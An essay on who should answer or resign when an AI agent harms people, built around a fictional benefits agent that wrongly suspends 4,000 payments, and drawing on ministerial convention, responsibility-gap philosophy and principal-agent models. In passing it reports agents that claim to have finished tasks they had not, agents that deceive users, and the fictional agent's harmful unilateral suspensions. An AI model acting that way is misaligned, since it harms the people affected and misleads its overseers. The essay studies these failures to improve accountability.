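# Who should resign when an AI agent causes harm under their authority

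## What it means to answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Organizations now give such systems work that employees used to do, and some of that work hurts people when it goes wrong. The people in charge can often truthfully say that they neither did the harm nor foresaw it. British ministers could say the same about harm done by civil servants, but a convention called individual ministerial responsibility traditionally required them to answer to Parliament for everything their departments did and, in grave cases, to resign. Whether organizations that use AI agents should have a similar rule, and who should resign under it, depends first on what "answering for" something means.

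In a fictional case, the benefits example, a benefits agency runs an AI agent to work through a backlog of unchecked claims. The agent reads case files, compares them with payroll and bank records, writes to claimants for missing documents, and can suspend payments. One Friday evening it messages several thousand claimants. Few have replied by Saturday, and the agent treats the others' silence as a refusal to cooperate. By Monday morning it has wrongly suspended 4,000 payments, and some claimants cannot pay their rent. Nobody had told the agent whether to count a day's silence as refusal.

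The case is invented, but the choice of work is realistic. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) lists clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition as the features that make public-sector tasks easy to automate, and benefit checks have all three.

Six people might answer for the weekend:

- The caseworker on weekend duty approved the suspensions, in twenty batches of 200, from a screen that showed names and a recommendation.
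- The agent's named owner, whom the agency had designated in advance as answerable for this particular agent, wrote its instructions and was supposed to review its work.
- A director approved the deployment six months earlier, after a trial.
- The agency's chief executive runs the whole organization and has never read the agent's instructions.
- The minister answers to Parliament for the agency and heard about the suspensions on the news.
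- The head of the firm that built the underlying model sold a general-purpose product and did not know that the agency used it to stop payments.

The firm is the developer, which builds the AI system, and the agency is the deployer, which puts it to work. If none of the six seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap.

### Answerability, blame and liability

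Answerability is the duty to explain what happened, to justify it or put it right, and to accept consequences. This duty is always owed to somebody. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The caseworker's forum is a line manager, and the minister's is Parliament. The head of the firm answers to a board, and perhaps to the agency as a customer, but the 4,000 claimants have no obvious forum in which to question that person.

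A person can owe an answer before anyone knows whether they deserve blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The driver immediately owes the owner an explanation, and whether the owner may blame the driver depends on that explanation. Swerving to avoid a child is a good enough reason, but swerving to avoid a snail is not, nor is a steering failure if the driver never had the car checked.

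Blameworthiness means deserving blame because of one's own fault, and the usual conditions for it are control and knowledge. A caseworker who could not have stopped the suspensions, or could not have known they were wrong, has a defence. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, sorts such defences into justifications and excuses. To justify approving the batches, the caseworker would argue that it was right, all things considered. To excuse it, the caseworker would concede that it was wrong but give good reasons for having trusted the screen. Both replies count as answering. Gardner also thinks that lawyers and philosophers have tied responsibility too closely to blame, when people often look for the responsible person because they want to know why the thing happened, as the 4,000 claimants may well want to know.

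Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, though Duff uses the word more broadly, for moral blame as well as criminal conviction. The law sometimes imposes liability on people who have done nothing wrong. Duff gives the example of the English offence of being found drunk in a highway, which a person commits even if they are there only because police officers carried them into the road.

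Small changes to the benefits example show that answerability, blame and liability can fall on different parties. Suppose the minister had taken office the Thursday before. On Monday the minister would be answerable for all 4,000 suspensions but would not deserve blame for any of them. Suppose instead that the trial report had warned about unanswered messages, and the director had read the warning and gone ahead anyway. The director would deserve blame but might not be personally liable, if the claimants' only legal claim was against the agency. If the firm had promised in its contract to cover the agency's losses, it would owe money even though nobody there had been careless.

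### Who caused it, and whose job it was

The word "responsible" has another ambiguity, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. He was responsible for the ship as its captain, and for its loss because of what he did. *Hart on Responsibility* lists these as role-responsibility and causal responsibility, two of the four senses Hart separated. The other two are liability and the mental capacity to be responsible for anything.

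A person has causal responsibility for harm that their own act or omission brought about. The caseworker has it because they pressed "approve" twenty times. Role responsibility comes with a post and its duties, including supervision. The named owner has it even if they were away all weekend with their phone off. The chief executive has a good deal of role responsibility but only a small and distant share of causal responsibility. A programmer at the firm who wrote a small part of the training software years ago has some causal connection to the harm but no duty towards the agency's claimants.

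The caseworker is the easiest person to find, and so a tempting one to punish, because the approvals carry a name and a time. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy must assign all responsibility for its results to people who have both discretion and something to lose. The paper uses Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who have something to lose but no real discretion, because they absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A caseworker who had two minutes for each list of 200 names and could not see the case files fits that description. A caseworker who could have opened any file but chose not to is more responsible for the harm.

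### How an agent differs from a program and from an employee

Before AI agents, an agency could have automated suspensions with a fixed rule that suspended payment if recorded income passed a set level. When a rule like that makes a mistake, an investigator can find the line of code, identify who approved it, and reproduce the error. The benefits agent had a goal, tools and instructions, and it put together the sequence of writing, waiting and suspending by itself, so an investigator may find no line that contains the mistake.

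*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and finds some idea of autonomous action in all of them. One of the seven defines an agent partly by the fact that nobody specified its behaviour in advance. If that definition is right, "I never told it to do that" will be true of nearly every harm an agent causes, so it is a weak excuse for a superior. Autonomy comes in degrees, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent that only executes a workflow people have laid down may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need much stricter testing and monitoring.

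The comparison with a human subordinate matters more here, because the ministerial convention developed around human subordinates. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of human delegation is unwritten. Employees learn an organization's purposes from training and from colleagues. A manager can ask whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they do not. An AI agent has no professional upbringing of that kind, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next time. A junior official who thought of cutting people off for not replying on a Saturday would probably have mentioned it to a colleague and been talked out of it.

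Baum and colleagues conclude that the person in charge has to write down in advance what an employee would have absorbed: the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, what it should consider, and when it should stop and call a human. This gives the named owner specific duties. In the benefits example, an instruction to halt after 50 suspensions in a day, enforced by the software, would have limited the harm to around a hundred people.

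Rewards and threats do not work well on AI agents either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) observes that bonuses and penalties influence human agents through their self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Human agents tend to fail by serving themselves, whereas AI agents, on Kolt's account, often fail because a task falls outside what their training covered. The contrast is not strict, since Kolt also notes that AI agents can deceive and manipulate users. But an AI agent has no post to lose, so a threat of dismissal has to work through the people around it.

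It must also be clear who answers for each agent. Agents can create other agents to do part of a job, as Kolt notes, and a large department may run many at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the result as accountability without visibility, meaning that the official who must answer for a department cannot tell which agents are working in it, who authorised them or what data they use. It proposes a register that ties every agent to the department and records its reporting line to that official. Without such a record, an agency would have to choose an agent's named owner after the harm, when everyone has a reason to decline.

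### The ladder of ministerial duties

Under individual ministerial responsibility, a minister is answerable because of the post they hold. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* (2012), ministers must account to Parliament for everything that they and their departments do or fail to do. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* describes duties that can be ranked from the lightest for the minister to the heaviest: inform, explain, apologise, put right, resign. After the benefits weekend, the minister would tell Parliament that 4,000 payments had stopped, explain why, apologise to the claimants, and see that the agency restored the money. Resignation is for when something has gone seriously wrong; the usual illustration is Sir Thomas Dugdale, who resigned in 1954 over his officials' conduct in the Crichel Down affair.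 All these duties rest on convention and precedent. Parliament can pass a vote of no confidence in a minister, but the vote has no formal effect, and the prime minister decides who stays.

Politicians disagree about how much blame the convention lets ministers avoid. Michael Howard, a former home secretary, told the Constitution Committee that ministers are accountable for everything within their department's remit but not responsible for all of it, where "responsible" means open to praise or blame. The committee disagreed, and held that there is no constitutional difference between the two words. The Institute for Government's view is closer to Howard's. It says ministers must always answer, but whether Parliament holds them responsible depends on what went wrong, who knew about it and what the minister does next. The dispute is mainly about blame, and hardly anyone thinks a minister may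 decline to inform Parliament because someone else was at fault.

### What a resignation is and what it might achieve

A person who resigns gives up the post themselves, while a person who is dismissed has it taken away by a superior. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982 over the failure to foresee Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, although the prime minister had not asked him to. Michael Howard, as home secretary, dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, in 1995 after a series of escapes. Many departures fall between the two, because the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* lets ministers stay only while they keep the prime minister's confidence, and a minister who has lost it may resign simply to avoid being dismissed.

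A fine takes money but leaves the person in post. Ministers who breach the Code's standards of conduct but keep the prime minister's confidence can also stay in post, though they may have to apologise publicly, take remedial action or lose their salary for a period. Those sanctions are for personal misconduct, not a department's failures. A criminal conviction requires an offence and proof in court, and it condemns the person as a wrongdoer. A resignation carries no such finding, even if newspapers often treat it as one.

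People may call for a resignation for different reasons. One is punishment, which makes sense only if the person deserves blame. It would be unjust to punish a minister who had only just taken office. Another is deterrence. A director who expects to lose the job over a disaster may read the report on the agent's trial run more carefully. Deterrence can prevent harm only if office-holders believe beforehand that the rule on resignation will apply to them.

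A resignation may also help restore trust. Claimants who have gone a week without money may not believe the agency's promises while the same people are making them. It may also allow a fresh start, because a new chief executive can scrap the agent without having to defend the decision to buy it. Estelle Morris's resignation as education secretary in 2002 was partly meant as a fresh start, since she had concluded that she was not up to the job. Finally, a resignation can acknowledge that the post carries responsibility, whatever its holder personally did. It could make sense for a blameless minister to resign for that reason, even though it would not make sense to punish them.

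Some of these aims conflict with the lower rungs of the ladder. The person who leaves may be the one best able to explain what happened, and their successor has to answer for someone else's decisions. The British government has faced this problem with officials, and in 2014 it changed its guidance so that select committees could question accounting officers, who answer to Parliament for a department's spending, about posts they had already left.

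### Three rival rules

Strict answerability is the rule closest to the old idea of the resigning minister. The office-holder loses the post whenever serious harm occurs, whether or not they were at fault. If the agency applied this rule to the chief executive, the chief executive would have to go as soon as it was clear that the harm was serious, whatever an inquiry found about the named owner's instructions or the caseworker's screen. Other writers use similar terms for duties that don't require anyone to leave office. Duff's "strict answerability" is a milder duty to explain oneself regardless of fault, and the "strict moral answerability" of Baum and colleagues is also a duty to answer.

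Under fault-based answerability, the office-holder bears the consequence only if an inquiry finds poor oversight. Someone must then decide what good oversight of an agent requires, including how long to trial it, how many checks to make, and what to tell it to do when nobody replies on a Saturday. Someone must also decide who has to prove what. Duff describes British food law, under which the prosecution need only show that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, and the shopkeeper escapes conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. A resignation rule could work the same way, with the named owner resigning unless they could show that the supervision had been sound. Missing records would then count against the person who should have kept them.

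The remaining rule would require officials to explain and repair the harm, but not to resign. The chief executive would publish an account of the weekend, restore the payments, compensate people for missed rent, change the agent or switch it off, and stay in office. The agency would keep the people who understand the system, but it would have less to threaten them with if the account turned out to be evasive.

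Which of the six people a rule applies to may matter as much as the choice of rule. Applying a strict rule to the minister would remove someone who could have refused to fund the agent but never saw it in use. Applying the same rule to the named owner would remove someone who saw it in use every day but may have had no say in whether the agency bought it.

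## Philosophical arguments about blame when an AI agent causes harm

It would be hard to justify removing a minister or named owner who was not responsible for what the agent did. Some philosophers argue that when a machine acts on its own initiative, nobody may be responsible for the harm. Critics reply that these philosophers overlook how much control people keep. Some writers also think an office-holder can fairly answer for harm even if they were not at fault.

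### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to atrocities by autonomous weapons. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen what would happen.
2. The people who build and operate a learning machine lack that control and foresight for some of the harm it does.
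3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

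A learning machine does not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

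Sparrow considers blaming the designers, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejects all three options. He rejects blaming the machine because nobody can punish it. An army could insist that the officer answer for the weapon, he argues, but the officer would then sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they could not control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Applied to a minister, this argument is the main objection to strict answerability.

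Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons as long as nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

The agent in the benefits example differs from Matthias's lift because agents built on language models usually don't change their own parameters while they work. They are hard to predict because they choose their own steps and because nobody can read their reasons off the model's internal numbers. This difference matters little to the argument, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can also open around systems that don't learn at all.

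### Which kind of responsibility is missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability, or blameworthiness. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher describes another gap, which arises when people want retribution but no one deserves it. A resignation affects each gap differently.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits example | What a resignation could do |
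|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone has a good excuse | Nothing, since leaving a post does not make a person guilty |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to each other | The caseworker cannot say why the screen recommended suspension | Nothing |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The minister cannot tell Parliament how the agent reached its decisions | Supply a consequence, but no explanation |
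| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to | Nobody thought it was their job to test what happened when claimants did not reply | Help beforehand, if the prospect of it makes people check |
| Retribution | A fitting target for the wish to punish | Claimants want somebody to suffer for it | Satisfy the wish, possibly at an innocent person's expense |

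The gap in public accountability is the closest to the concerns of the ministerial convention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to a change in who decides cases. Much of that power has passed from officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that are not accountable to Parliament. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare. If a minister resigned over such a failure, the public would see a consequence but still have no explanation from the contractor. A contract that gave the agency access to the firm's records would do more to close this gap.

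Danaher thinks the retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability, partly because an insurer can pay compensation without having done anything wrong, but punishment is fair only if the person deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take up Danaher's warning that frustrated anger may feed the desire for a scapegoat. A resignation can calm that anger whether or not the person who leaves did anything wrong, which makes it politically attractive and dangerous.

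### Is there a gap at all?

The second premise, that the people in charge lack control and foresight, is the easiest to dispute. Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise draws on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility between people at different levels.

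The benefits example supports them. The named owner could not choose which claimants the agent would write to on Friday evening, but could have limited how many payments it could stop in a day. Nobody foresaw that it would treat a day's silence as refusal, but anyone who lets an agent stop payments can foresee that it will stop some wrongly. The second premise is therefore plausible for the agent's particular mistake and much less plausible for the 4,000 suspensions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. He treats that as a separate matter, but it may be the main one for an agency deciding who should answer for the harm.

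Other critics question whether a responsibility gap would matter. Peter Königs thinks existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more detailed argument by Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable in such cases. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the total risk, and the risk to each person, as far as technology allowed.

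Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care with a bridge involves, while the dispute about AI is largely about what reasonable care would be. That is a good reply where an agency has no accepted standard for testing an AI agent, and it will get weaker as such standards develop. What the harmed people want also matters. A compensation scheme could pay the claimants' missed rent without finding anyone at fault, but they still wouldn't know why their money had stopped.

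Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and emphasises corrective responsibility, which is responsibility for what should now be put right. On this view, the chief executive may be responsible for restoring the payments and changing the agent even if nobody deserves blame for what happened over the weekend. This answers the argument only by using "responsible" in a wider sense than Matthias does. The wider sense is still useful to the agency, because somebody has to carry out the repairs.

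Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replace the idea of responsibility gaps with that of control gaps. They think that no one is to blame for some harms, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for others. In their view, the real failure is building a machine whose risks are higher than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues adopt this framing. After the benefits weekend, the agency should therefore first ask whether the agent was safe enough to use. If it wasn't, a resignation would help only if the successor was more likely to fix it.

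The third premise has critics too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with ships. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious for this to work. The paper suggests that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The strongest case for this is an agent that pays its own server costs and keeps running after its owner has died. Claimants don't need this remedy against a benefits agency, which is easy to find and can pay, and seizing the software would not give them an explanation.

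These objections leave a much smaller responsibility gap than Matthias described. The gap remains where an agency tested the agent properly, limited what it could do and checked its work, but the agent still did something harmful that nobody had thought of.

### Many hands

Organizations could lose track of responsibility long before they had AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose the agency had given its backlog to forty temporary clerks, with the same vague instruction about claimants who failed to cooperate. The director would have approved the plan, somebody else would have drafted the instruction, and each clerk would have stopped a hundred payments, so everyone's contribution would still look small. Santoni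 de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse because it adds suppliers, data sources and systems that people cannot easily explain.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person had an action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A responsibility gap exists when nobody had such an action. In many American states, for example, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither alone could have saved the prisoner.

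That result is odd because both made the wrong decision, and Jiang and Naumov note that both would be responsible under another standard definition. Whether a gap exists can therefore depend on the definition as much as on the facts.

They also describe the opposite problem, diffusion, in which several people are responsible and each can blame the others. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting. Letting a single person decide everything is one sure way to avoid both problems. For some purposes, the ministerial convention treats the minister as if they had decided alone, although everybody knows that many people made the decision.

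Changing the order of decisions can also work if the last person to act can always prevent the harm. The caseworker in the benefits example acted last and could formally have refused every batch, but with two minutes for 200 names, had no real power to prevent the harm. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, even where everyone acts once and in a fixed order, there is no efficient general way to check a decision process for gaps. This supports naming an owner for each agent in advance, since a large agency cannot count on finding every gap by inspection.

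### A claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further. They claim to prove that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility among individuals. They give each person or machine a share of responsibility for an outcome and lay down four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the chance of the outcome can have a share.
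- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to one.

The theorem applies only to loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor's information cannot predict. Let *A* be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − *A*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares can total at most *n*(1 − *A*). When only the loop's members affect a result, nobody outside can take the remainder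 under the first axiom, so the shares cannot add up to one if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

If the benefits agent had adjusted its recommendations over the weekend in response to the caseworker's approvals, the two would have formed a loop. If 80% of the agent's actions fell outside what the caseworker would approve, and the caseworker's information could not predict 70% of the agent's beliefs, *A* would be 0.56, above the loop's threshold of 0.5. Neither could then bear more than 44% of the responsibility. Together they could bear at most 88%, leaving 12% with nobody.

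If the agent had only produced lists for the caseworker to approve, there would have been no loop and the theorem would not have applied. One of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three examples also has no loop, because officials review the AI systems' work before acting, so the theorem does not apply there either. The other two have loops but fall below the threshold of 0.667. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621. The trading system crosses the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.700, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility over. They also simulated 3,000 randomly generated systems to test the model's internal consistency, using no data from real organizations.

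The axioms are harder to accept than they look, even when no AI is involved. If a driver runs a red light, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting somebody, and does hit somebody, the driver is plainly to blame. Yet the second axiom limits the driver's share of the blame to 1%, and there may be nobody to bear the other 99%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the probabilities of everyone who contributed add up to at least one, which is false of many ordinary accidents.

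Their limit on foresight is also doubtful, because it puts everyone's foresight at zero when an agent is fully autonomous (*A* = 1). A person who cannot predict a coin toss at all still gives heads a probability of one half. An agent's unpredictability makes other people's estimates less informative, but that doesn't mean the estimates fall to zero.

Baum and colleagues think the person supervising an agent and the firm that supplied it can both be fully answerable for the same harm. They reject the completeness axiom's picture of responsibility as a fixed total, in which more for one person means less for another. If two people push a car off a cliff together, for example, the other's involvement doesn't halve either person's responsibility.

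Even if every step of the proof were sound, an organization could still adopt a rule like the ministerial one. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that an organization can satisfy the last two axioms by designating one overseer if it gives up the first two. The ministerial convention has always given up the first two, because it requires ministers to answer for things they neither did nor foresaw. Oversight would also still be useful. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that more transparency cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy, but on their own measure transparency lowers autonomy and can bring a system back under the threshold.

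### Answering without fault

Consent is one possible reason why an office-holder should answer for something they neither did nor foresaw. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow by proposing "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, in return for the prestige of the office. This agreement may be the person's only connection with the harm. Ministers arguably make a similar agreement when they take office, and the agency's director could make one explicitly by signing a statement before the agent goes live.

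However, a man who agrees to go to prison for his brother's burglaries does not become guilty of them. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects to the idea that a commander could take on liability to blame and punishment by consenting to it, and defends a narrower view. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, even after it has happened, much as they can bind themselves by a promise. If the chief executive announced on Monday, "I will answer for this," the claimants would be entitled to question the chief executive, but they would have no new reason to think the chief executive guilty.

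Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, think that some people must answer even if they have made no such declaration. They develop the argument in reply to David Shoemaker, who holds that a person is answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that there is no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. On Saturday the named owner had no chance to notice that the agent was misreading silence, but they had already had six months to rewrite the instructions, set limits and read the agent's records. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against harming claimants, so the owner had the earlier kind of opportunity and has to answer even if the precautions were good.

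The owner may answer by offering a justification or an excuse, by showing that the harm lay outside their duties, or by acknowledging it and apologising. Whether blame is appropriate depends on the answer, as it did for Duff's driver who hit a parked car.

This account of the named owner's position is persuasive. It is less suited to the minister who took office the Thursday before, because that minister had only one working day to take precautions. Champagne and Tonkens can explain that case better, since the minister accepted the post along with whatever was already going on in the department. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people share the supervision or an institution is in charge, and both are usually true of a government department.

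A duty to answer also does not imply a duty to resign. A named owner who fully explains what happened over the weekend and shows that the supervision was sound has fulfilled that duty. The account therefore gives much stronger support to a rule that officials must explain and repair the harm than to strict answerability.

It may also leave fewer people blameless than it first appears to. Baum and colleagues say that if nobody can oversee a high-risk agent properly, the organization should put off using it. They think the record of agents already in use suggests that proper oversight is not yet possible. If they are right, a chief executive who lets an agent stop benefit payments today may be at fault for using it at all, however carefully staff supervise it.

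Trystan Goetze offers a different basis, vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what somebody or something else did. It rests on "moral entanglement", a close tie between the responsible person and whoever or whatever acted. For example, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and pay for the glass, even though the parent didn't throw the ball. But parents cannot resign, and nobody would think better of them for resigning if they could. Entanglement is a good reason for an office-holder to apologise and put things right, and it may even be a reason to stay until that work is done.

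Bernard Williams used the term agent-regret for the feeling that often goes with such cases. In his example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels something that a bystander does not. Other people will tell the driver that he is not to blame, but they would think it strange if he accepted this too easily. Agent-regret may help to explain why a blameless minister feels they have to resign and why the public finds the resignation fitting. But it gives other people little ground to demand a resignation, just as it would be cruel to demand that the driver give up his licence. It also belongs most naturally to the person who did the act, and the caseworker who pressed "approve" is more like the driver than the minister is.

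### Scapegoats and crumple zones

The caseworker, as the human nearest to the agent, is the person most likely to become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the machine and the organization behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame even though a misleading light in the control room had indicated that an open valve was shut.

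Suppose an agency made a junior manager the named owner of an AI agent, gave them no power to stop it, and required them to accept responsibility for it in advance to keep their job. Their consent would mean very little. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal is more plausible because it concerns people of high standing, who can refuse the post and get something in return for accepting it. The arrangement is fair to a named owner only if they also have enough time to inspect the agent's work and the authority to switch it off.

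Senior people can be scapegoats too. After its chief executive resigned, an agency could keep the same agent, supplier and instructions and treat the matter as closed. This would be less unfair than blaming the caseworker, because the chief executive had far more power, but claimants would be no safer. Seniority alone therefore does not answer the scapegoat objection. The person who resigns needs to have had real control over how the agency used the agent, and the inquiry needs to continue after they leave.

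### How far an AI agent resembles a civil servant

Ministers have long answered for subordinates they could not watch, so an AI agent may look like one more subordinate. How well the comparison works depends on what a superior can do with a human subordinate and with an AI agent.

A superior can instruct both human officials and AI agents, but an agent needs in writing much that an official would pick up from colleagues. Even good written instructions can fail when the harm comes from a pattern of decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines some meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision. A human secretary who knew the students would probably notice. With the agent, the research leader has to find the pattern in the records and revise the instructions, and do so again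 when the next pattern appears.

An agent can explain its actions on request, but the explanation may be false. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Matthias observed that nobody can look inside a neural network and read what it has learned, so people have to test it instead. He added that the same is true of other people, which is why schools set examinations. But investigators who have kept the agent and its records can test it far more thoroughly than they could test an official, because they can make the agent repeat the task under the same conditions. They could run the benefits agent on the same 4,000 files again with one sentence of its instructions changed, and see how many payments it stopped.

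The comparison between an AI agent and a human official is weakest on discipline. The agency can retrain, restrict or delete an AI agent, but the agent can't deserve any of these as punishment. When an official does something wrong, part of the blame stays with the official, and the minister can point to that when answering to Parliament. Because an AI agent can't take any blame, all of it has to go to the people around the agent or to nobody, which puts more pressure on whoever holds the senior post.

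An agency can switch off an AI agent quickly and without an employment tribunal, but a new agent built on the same model is likely to make the same mistake. Forty copies of one agent may also all read a vague instruction in the same way, whereas forty clerks would have read it differently and one might have asked what it meant. The harm can therefore be larger and happen faster than a minister would expect from human staff, which is a good reason to hold superiors to a stricter standard on limits and testing.

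The ministerial analogy therefore holds best for the decisions a superior actually makes about an agent, including what work to give it, how much it may do without asking, and when to stop it. A minister who delegates to officials makes much the same decisions and cannot check every case either. The analogy does not hold for the model itself. Civil servants work within a hierarchy that leads up to the minister, but an AI agent's behaviour depends partly on an outside firm that the minister can control only through a contract. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider must answer for the failure when the instructions were reasonable and the system did not follow them. If the firm had updated its model on the Friday afternoon and changed how the agent interpreted silence, the minister would still have had to report to Parliament on Monday, although only the firm could have explained the change.

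## Models of how a resignation rule changes behaviour

A resignation rule might be unfair to the person who leaves but still worth having if the threat of losing their jobs made officials supervise AI agents better. Economists and political scientists have modelled when such threats work. Their models can show which facts determine whether a strict or a fault-based rule is better, but they can't establish how real ministers or named owners behave.

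### What a bad result reveals about effort

The usual starting point is the principal-agent model. A principal, such as a prime minister or a company board, depends on someone whose effort the principal cannot see. (Economists call this person the agent, but "office-holder" avoids confusion with AI agents.) *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) presents a version in which the result *x* is the sum of effort *e* and luck *ε*, and the principal sees only *x*. The office-holder would rather avoid effort, and a fixed salary gives no reason to make it. Pay that depends on *x* gives the office-holder a reason to work, but it also varies with luck, so someone who dislikes risk will want more pay in return.

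If the office-holder can choose only high or low effort, the best contract depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The contract penalises a result when this ratio is below one, and the penalty grows as the ratio falls. If a weekend like the one in the benefits example happened to 1% of agencies with good oversight and 10% of those with poor oversight, the ratio would be 0.1 and the penalty heavy. If the figures were 9% and 10%, the ratio would be 0.9 and the penalty slight.

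Holmström points out that the principal already knows the contract has persuaded the office-holder to work hard, and so can infer nothing about effort from a bad result. Anyone penalised was unlucky, but a threat that the principal never carried out would motivate nobody. A resignation rule that works purely by deterrence therefore removes blameless people by design, which is what Sparrow's argument condemns.

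Holmström's informativeness principle, from *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), is that any further signal, such as an inquiry's report, can improve a contract if it adds information about effort, however imperfect the signal is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb showed in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2018) that the principle can fail without a mathematical shortcut used to derive it, so it is a strong presumption that may not hold in every case.

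The principle also helps decide how much the size of a harm should matter. Holmström gives the example of a householder who can make a burglary less likely but cannot affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should cover all but a fixed amount of any loss, because the size of the loss is not evidence of how careful the householder was. At the benefits agency, however, a daily limit on suspensions would have stopped the agent far sooner, so the total of 4,000 is evidence about the named owner's oversight.

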